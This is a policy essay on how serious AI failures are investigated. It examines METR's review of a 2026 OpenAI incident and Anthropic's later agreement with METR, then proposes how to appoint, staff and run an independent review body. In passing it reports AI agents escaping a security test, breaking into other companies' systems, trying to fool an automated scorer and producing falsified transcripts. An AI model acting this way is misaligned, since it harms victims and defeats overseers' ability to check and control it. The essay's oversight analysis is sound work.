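
Casar overstated some details in his letter. He wrote that OpenAI allowed evaluations to continue after the July alert, whereas OpenAI's account implies a short pause. He also wrote that the agents altered records to avoid detection, but METR found that they were trying to fool the automated scorer. He was right, however, that a report limited to seven questions cannot answer the others. His exchange with OpenAI also shows how a company benefits from admitting outsiders, because it can offer their report to a legislator who asks for the evidence.

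Some critics said the report was not independent because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite METR again. Others thought the team was too small. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who said that everyone known to have examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They added that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct.

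Governments did have some power to compel evidence. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The Senate also opened an inquiry, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. These bodies can demand the emails and internal messages that were outside METR's task, but they may struggle to review a million message board entries.

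METR answered much of the criticism in the report itself by stating what it could not examine and how the work might be wrong. It also argued that bringing in researchers was valuable even before OpenAI had finished its own investigation. OpenAI's published answers are narrower. It explained the dates and said that after the incident it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted research access to it.

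Locking up the model after it attacked another company was a sensible precaution, but it prevented reruns of the incident like those that led Anthropic to withdraw its first diagnosis. OpenAI could in principle have run such tests in a sealed environment, with METR choosing the conditions. Without these tests, METR had to infer the agents' motives largely from their written reasoning, which Anthropic had found did not reliably predict what its own models would do.

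METR could also have refused such limited terms. The public would then have had only OpenAI's account of the agents' behaviour, which gave a different motive and didn't mention the 96 falsified transcripts. A refusal might have won better terms, but OpenAI didn't have to admit anyone. Accepting was reasonable because METR published the limits. But it is misleading to cite METR's work as an independent investigation of the whole incident, because it covered only the agents' behaviour over a few days.

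### METR's later agreement with Anthropic

By 9 September Anthropic had signed a broader agreement with METR, covering the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic, the investigation runs for an initial eight weeks and both sides must agree to any extension, but the company intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

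The wider period is a clear improvement because it lets METR look for earlier examples of the same behaviour. Permission for staff to speak may matter just as much, because without it an engineer bound by a confidentiality agreement would have to guess which answers were safe to give, and would probably be cautious.

It is less clear what Anthropic can remove from the resulting report. METR's other reviews of Anthropic's work that autumn suggest a range of possibilities. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions but expected different terms in future.

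Two reviews in November examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact non-public information but could not stop METR from disclosing the redactions or whether the findings depended on the missing information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but publicly disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, calling it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

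The other review shows the limits of that protection. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but readers had to take those conclusions largely on trust.

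No METR report on the four incidents seems to have appeared by early December 2026. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November, so the two sides may have extended the work or still be editing the report. METR's list of updates showed no such report in late November, but the list also omits the August report on OpenAI, so it is weak evidence.

The table shows how the two arrangements score on the five controls that make a body independent. Anthropic's scores are provisional because they are based on the company's promises.

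| Control | OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Anthropic, from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Weak. OpenAI chose the investigators and decided after each visit whether to invite them back | Partial. Anthropic chose METR but committed to an initial eight weeks |
| Money | Strong. No fee, though OpenAI supplied the computing | Probably strong. METR's standard policy is to take no fee |
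| Access | Partial. Nearly complete transcripts in the end, but no main model and no direct search of OpenAI's systems | Stronger on paper. Wide access to transcripts, and staff may share confidential information |
| Terms of reference | Weak. OpenAI set the dates, and the agreement excluded training, safeguards and the company's response | Partial. Four named incidents, with transcripts from outside their dates |
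| Editorial control | Partial. OpenAI could redact, and METR could tell readers about it | Unclear. In separate work in November, Anthropic could redact and METR could disclose it |

Both arrangements do best on money, which people tend to ask about first, and worse on the controls that determine what investigators can see. The fixed term may be Anthropic's most useful concession. At OpenAI, investigators needed a new invitation each time they found a gap, and they were negotiating for it while OpenAI reviewed their draft.

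## Setting up a review body for a serious AI failure, step by step

METR had to negotiate for every extra batch of transcripts because no law entitled it to any. Several American proposals from 2026 would give investigators firmer rights, but Congress has been slow to act on AI. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Anyone setting up a review body soon will probably have to rely on a contract or existing powers.

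### The American proposals

Senator Ed Markey's bill, introduced in September, would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, similar to the NTSB. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms, according to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*. No more than three could come from one party. The board would employ engineers and forensic specialists, and it could subpoena witnesses and examine near misses and gaps in federal oversight. It would not assign legal fault.

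The board would share the NTSB's structure and its main weakness. If the president may dismiss NTSB members at will, a five-year term would probably give Markey's members little protection either. The bill's coverage is also narrow. The board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company, so the July incident would qualify only if its systems counted as critical infrastructure. The provision on near misses might not help, because it covers "narrowly averted" hacks and the July hack took place. An agent that cancelled hospital drug orders without hacking anything would probably fall outside the bill.

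Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body with a wider remit. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that it would investigate serious AI incidents in general, compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. They also propose limits to protect developers. An investigation would require a clear trigger and cover only the incident, the law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority over others.

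Two of those limits need careful drafting. "Bound to the incident" should refer to the incident's causes, not its dates, or a developer's lawyers could use the phrase to exclude an earlier warning. Giving one agency priority makes sense while people are collecting evidence, but it should not stop others from investigating later. Three other bodies studied the Fukushima accident, which is partly why readers could see how weak TEPCO's first account was.

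GovAI's September brief recommends that the law require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those in training, testing or internal use. Its summary does not specify who would carry out the investigations. The law would also specify what data developers must preserve and require better ways of tracing an agent to its developer. Tracing matters because victims cannot demand records from a company they have not identified. For example, Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

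The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require the largest developers to retain a licensed auditor, called an "independent verification organization". The bill grew out of a longer draft from Rep. Trahan's office, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), which defines an audit as a check on a developer's compliance and on the adequacy of its risk management. Such audits are useful, but they do not explain why a particular agent escaped. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the developers.

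Licences and annual reports may not keep verifiers honest if developers choose and pay them, just as certificates did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. The bill would be stronger if the Commerce Department assigned the verifiers and paid them from a common fund.

FRONTIER would also require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, including any loss of control that hurt no one. But the official who received the reports could not demand documents. Because the bill would override state rules on incident reporting, a state with its own review board might lose the reports it needs to know when to start work. A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Senate leaders in September to make independent audits mandatory and leave states free to add stricter rules.

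The White House's process is also about reporting. Hoefer writes that its task force is looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (where a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, and an under secretary of war is designing the process. These officials can act quickly on a report, but military and intelligence agencies also use AI and would have a stake in any finding about a system they had bought.

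The agency that hosts a board can create a similar problem. In July Sen. Warner's office (2026) published a bill under which the commerce secretary would set up an AI risk board inside the standards institute NIST. NIST helped write the federal advice on handling agent incidents, so if a company followed that advice and still had a failure, the board might have to criticise its own host. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes another proposal, which a bipartisan group made in November. The first things to check in any such bill are whether the board can demand evidence and whether a later administration could dismiss all its members, since the old Cyber Safety Review Board was weak on both.

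| Proposal | Who would investigate | What it covers | Power over evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's bill | Five members appointed by the president | Agent-led hacks of federal systems or critical infrastructure; near misses | Subpoenas |
| Arnold and Llerena | A federal body, with outside experts | Serious AI incidents that meet a clear trigger | Compelled documents and testimony; examination of systems |
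| GovAI's brief | Independent investigators | Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including in testing | Developers must preserve specified data |
| FRONTIER Act | Nobody; licensed verifiers audit the largest developers | Compliance and risk management | None for the official who receives incident reports |
| White House process | Mainly the developer | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents | Voluntary practices for preserving evidence |

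### Objections to a new agency

Some lawmakers doubt that the country needs another law. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Republicans complained at the start of December that the government was not enforcing the laws it already had. This is a fair objection to new prohibitions, but a weaker one to an investigating body, which would look for causes rather than broken rules.

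Cost is easier to estimate. The NTSB's recent funding of $145 million for about 416 employees is roughly $350,000 each. At that rate, an AI board with 40 staff would cost about $14 million a year, or $28 million if its specialists cost twice as much. For comparison, the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for a federal AI standards centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Rerunning a large model hundreds of times would also be expensive, but a law could make the developer provide the computing.

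Developers worry that investigators would leak trade secrets or reveal new methods to attackers. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill described by Rep. Moran's office, would reduce this risk by protecting sensitive and security-relevant information and letting developers file a first report and add to it later. A board could also withhold dangerous details, as long as the developer does not decide alone which details are dangerous.

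For a company, hiring a good security firm would be faster than waiting for an agency. But as DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) notes, firms that respond to incidents have to think about their current and former clients. They also see only the systems they are hired to examine, whereas a permanent body could compare failures across companies.

The hardest objection to answer is that few people understand these systems well enough to investigate them, and most of those people work for AI companies. A new agency would have to compete for them while paying government salaries. It could borrow specialists for single cases, but strict rules on conflicts of interest could leave it with no one to borrow.

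### The trigger and the first days

Facts that someone can observe within a day or two should trigger an investigation. The federal guidance published in October is a good starting point. Hoefer explains that a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if this affects nobody outside the developer. A near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

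That definition needs changes before it can serve as a trigger. It excludes cases in which an attacker's planted instructions were the main cause, and investigators may not learn the main cause until they have nearly finished. It might also miss an agent like Larkfield's, which was allowed to cancel orders and cancelled far too many.

A simpler rule would be to investigate whenever an AI system causes major harm or an agent enters someone else's computers without permission. There will be too many smaller incidents and near misses to examine them all, so the body could examine a random sample each year. Developers would then know that any of their reports might be checked.

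Victims should be able to ask for an investigation too. OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency in June 2026, but the company learned of it only in August, according to Johnson. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI notified the government on 10 September by emailing a general inbox. A review body needs a duty officer whose address every developer and hosting company knows. If that officer declines a case, the body should publish the reason within about ten days.

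The review body's first order should be to preserve evidence. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a bill that would make companies keep model weights and telemetry (the automatic record of what a system did). Keeping the weights is of little use if nobody is allowed to run them, as METR found when OpenAI locked away its main model. The order should also require a sealed environment where investigators can repeat the incident.

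### Appointment and terms of reference

Someone who made none of the decisions under investigation should appoint the body's members. For a failure inside a private company, a legislative committee or a national academy of engineering could choose them, but a ministry that had approved the system should not. The company and the victims can object to a nominee in writing, but the appointer decides.

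The US House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together after security incidents, according to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. Briefings like these can help lawmakers decide whether to appoint an inquiry, but they are a poor substitute for one because the developer would still choose which facts to present.

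A company that wants a credible voluntary inquiry can give up control of it by contract. It would ask an academy to name the members, put the whole budget into an account it cannot draw on, and give up the right to end the work early. The company would lose some control over an unwelcome report, but it could offer a sceptical legislator better evidence of independence than OpenAI could.

The terms of reference should consist of questions. For an incident like the one in July 2026, they might be:

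- What did the agents do, from the first sign of the behaviour to the last?
- What in their training, instructions and test environment made it likely?
- Who saw earlier signs, and what did they decide to do?
- Why did the safeguards fail, and would the proposed fixes have stopped the incident?
- Could the same thing happen at other developers?

OpenAI's agreement with METR covered a large part of the first question but excluded much of the rest. The terms should have no start date, so that members can trace a cause as far back as the evidence allows. Members should announce any question they add, but should not need anyone's consent to add it. The body can leave legal liability to the courts.

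### Members and their ties

Five members is a reasonable size. If three are enough to decide, the body can lose two and still finish. The chair should have run investigations before. Of the other four, two should have trained or tested large models, one should know computer security, and one should understand how organisations make mistakes. The appointer should name two alternates, who read everything but vote only if a member leaves.

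The members should not all begin with the same theory. Before they see any evidence, each could give the appointer a sealed note with a first guess about the cause and what would change it. If all five guesses were the same, the appointer could replace a nominee. The notes should stay private until the final report so that nobody feels bound to a first guess. Publishing them with the report would show who had changed their mind. This would take little effort, but it has not been tested.

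Each candidate should declare:

- shares, grants, fees and free computing from any AI developer in the past three years
- jobs held, applied for or offered, including those of close relatives
- whether their employer depends on a developer for access to models
- agreements that restrict what they may say
- public statements about the incident

The body should publish these declarations without private details such as relatives' names. Disclosure alone may do little to reduce bias, so somebody must then act on the declarations. A retired judge, or someone else with no part in the inquiry, could decide each case within a week and publish short reasons.

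The judge should exclude anyone who stands to gain or lose money from the finding, took part in a decision under review or has already publicly stated the cause of the failure. A member with a narrower tie can stay on the body and be recused only from the findings that the tie affects. For example, a member who once advised the company that supplied the test software could stand aside from the findings about that software.

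### Staff and access to evidence

The lead investigator and the people who draft the report should work only for the review body and have no job waiting at the company. The company's engineers can help as representatives of a party. If the staff use AI to read transcripts, they should set aside time to check its work.

The law or contract should list what the investigators can obtain: the raw logs, the model, the training records, the company's internal post-mortem and the messages in which managers made decisions. It should also release current and former staff from confidentiality agreements for the inquiry. If the arrangement is voluntary, these duties should remain binding even if the two sides fall into dispute.

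Investigators should keep an access log showing when they asked for each item, when they received it and what the company held back. Publishing the log with the report would take almost no extra work and would let readers see whether a gap in the findings came from a lack of evidence or from a refusal. Investigators should also test whether the records are complete, as METR did.

### Publication, dissent and follow-up

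The body should issue a warning as soon as it finds a weakness that other developers may share. A short factual statement could follow after 30 days and a full report within nine months. If the work takes longer, the body should publish the reasons for the delay.

Before publication, the company and other parties would have two weeks to point out errors and mark secrets. The body would decide which changes to accept, and it would publish the substantial comments. A security specialist without ties to the company could settle disputes over redactions. Every redaction should be visible, with a note on whether a finding depends on the missing passage. The company and readers should receive the final version on the same day.

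Any member may publish a dissenting report alongside the main one, with help from the same staff. A dissent is most useful if it identifies the finding the member rejects and the evidence that would settle the matter.

GovAI recommends that developers make plans to fix failures and that somebody check that the plans are carried out. Each recommendation should therefore name an organisation, which would have 90 days to answer it. A temporary body should keep enough money for two progress reports, after six months and a year, or hand the task to a permanent agency. The temporary body must also decide at the start who may see its evidence later, to avoid the trouble that Japan's regulator had with the Fukushima commission's interview records.

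### Eight candidates for one panel

In an invented case modelled on events in July 2026, AI agents belonging to the developer Tarnbrook escape a security test and break into Pellworth, a company that hosts other firms' software. A national academy has to appoint five members to the review body, and eight people offer to help.

| Candidate | Role | Reason | What would change the role |
|---|---|---|---|
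| A crash investigator with 20 years in rail accidents | Member and chair | Knows how to question witnesses and test explanations; has no ties | A close relative on Tarnbrook's staff |
| An academic whose laboratory gets 40% of its money from Tarnbrook | Assessor | Understands how training shapes agents, but a harsh finding could cost her colleagues their jobs | If the funding had ended four years ago, she could be a member |
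| An evaluator who needs access to Tarnbrook's unreleased models | Assessor | Can design and repeat tests, but has a reason to soften the text | If he had approved this model before the test, he would be a witness |
| A former employee who owns Tarnbrook shares she cannot sell | Witness | Helped build the test environment and would lose money if the finding were harsh | If she had worked on something else, she could be an assessor |
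| A former employee who sold his shares when he left three years ago | Member | Knows how the company works and had no part in the decisions | Without a written release from his confidentiality agreement, he could not serve |
| A public critic who has written against testing hacking agents on connected computers | Member | Has views on the subject but has not said what caused this failure | If she had blamed Tarnbrook's training on television, she could only review the draft |
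| The security chief of a rival developer | None | Her employer could win customers from the finding and would learn Tarnbrook's weaknesses | None while she works there |
| An engineer from Pellworth | Representative of a party | Has the victim's logs, but also a reason to play down Pellworth's own weak defences | If he had been on duty during the attack, he would be a witness |

The roles of the two assessors are the hardest to decide. Both know more about AI agents than the crash investigator does, and a panel that ignored them could get the technical cause wrong. As assessors, they can see the relevant evidence and correct the members' mistakes, but members without their ties decide how much weight to give the company's decisions. The academy should ask them separate questions, because they both depend on Tarnbrook and might share the same bias.

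The rival's security chief can still help without a role in the review by having her company run the same test on its own models. If her company's agents also escape, Tarnbrook's training is less likely to be the whole explanation.

Tarnbrook would probably object that a critic and a former employee make the panel hostile, though they hold only two of the five votes and neither is the chair. The objection should still affect how the academy fills the last two seats, which none of the eight candidates can take. One seat should go to a computer security specialist and the other to somebody who has trained large models. At least one of them should start out suspecting the test environment more than the company's culture. Finding them may be the hardest part of the process.

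### How exclusion rules shrink the pool

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 200 people know enough about training and testing AI agents to be useful:

- 40 work for the developer under investigation, and all of them own shares in it.
- 70 work for rival developers, and all of them own shares in their employers.
- 24 have left AI companies but kept their shares. Ten of them have also taken a public position on AI regulation.
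- 50 are academics or independent evaluators. The developer has recently supported 30 of them with money, computing or special access, and eight of those have also taken a public position. Of the other 20, 12 have taken one.
- 16 work in government or elsewhere, and six of them have taken a public position.

A cautious appointer adopts five rules, and only 18 of the 200 people satisfy all of them. To see how much each rule shrinks the pool, it is better to count the people who break that rule and no other than to count everyone it excludes. Many people break more than one rule, so dropping a single rule would not make them eligible.

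| Who the rule excludes | People excluded if this were the only rule | People regained by dropping it and keeping the other four |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | 40 | 0 |
| Rivals' staff | 70 | 0 |
| Owners of shares in any AI developer | 134 | 14 |
| People the developer has recently supported | 30 | 22 |
| People with a public position on AI regulation | 36 | 18 |

The rule against shareholders excludes by far the most people, but most of them work for AI companies and could not serve anyway. The rule on recent support excludes the fewest people when applied alone, yet dropping it would enlarge the pool the most, from 18 to 40.

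The appointer could narrow the rule on support instead of dropping it. If 12 of the 22 had received only a small amount of free computing, they could serve under a rule that covered only larger support. The rule on public positions is easier to give up, because having a view on regulation does not mean having prejudged the incident. If the appointer excluded only people who had announced the cause of this incident, 15 of the 18 might return. If four of the eight people who broke both rules also passed the narrower versions, the pool would grow to 49.

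If one in three eligible specialists agrees to serve, the strict rules leave six and the narrower ones about 16. A body that needed three technical members, two assessors and six specialist staff could fill all 11 posts only under the narrower rules. It might instead apply the strict rules to members and the narrower ones to everyone else.

A real pool would have different proportions, and a small change could alter which rule excludes the most candidates. If more former employees had kept their shares, for example, it might be the rule against shareholders. An appointer can make the same table for an actual list of candidates in an afternoon, and should do so before announcing any rules.

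### Signs that a body is failing

Some of these signs are visible from outside, and others only to members and staff.

- The investigators cannot estimate what share of the relevant records they have seen.
- The company answers requests for raw files with summaries or presentations.
- Members learn from the press about events that the company already knew about.
- A question in the terms of reference disappears from later statements without explanation.
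- Recusals leave only members who began with the same theory.
- Specialist staff resign before the report is finished, or leave for the company under investigation.
- Other developers run the same risk for weeks after investigators have found it, and no warning appears.
- The final explanation matches the company's first one, and the report does not describe any test of an alternative.
- Every named cause is a faulty tool or a junior employee's mistake, although managers approved the work.
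- The summary is milder than the chapters behind it.
- The recommendations repeat fixes that the company had already announced.

One of these signs alone can have an innocent explanation. For instance, a good report would agree with the company's first account if that account was correct. If several signs appear together, the appointer should ask for the access log and the drafts.

Members have more options than outsiders when evidence is withheld. They can publish a list of unanswered requests, ask the appointer for stronger powers, or pause the work until they receive the evidence. Resigning in public attracts attention, but it also removes the person most willing to object, and the remaining members may finish the report without a dissent. Resigning makes most sense when the body has already refused to publish a dissent.
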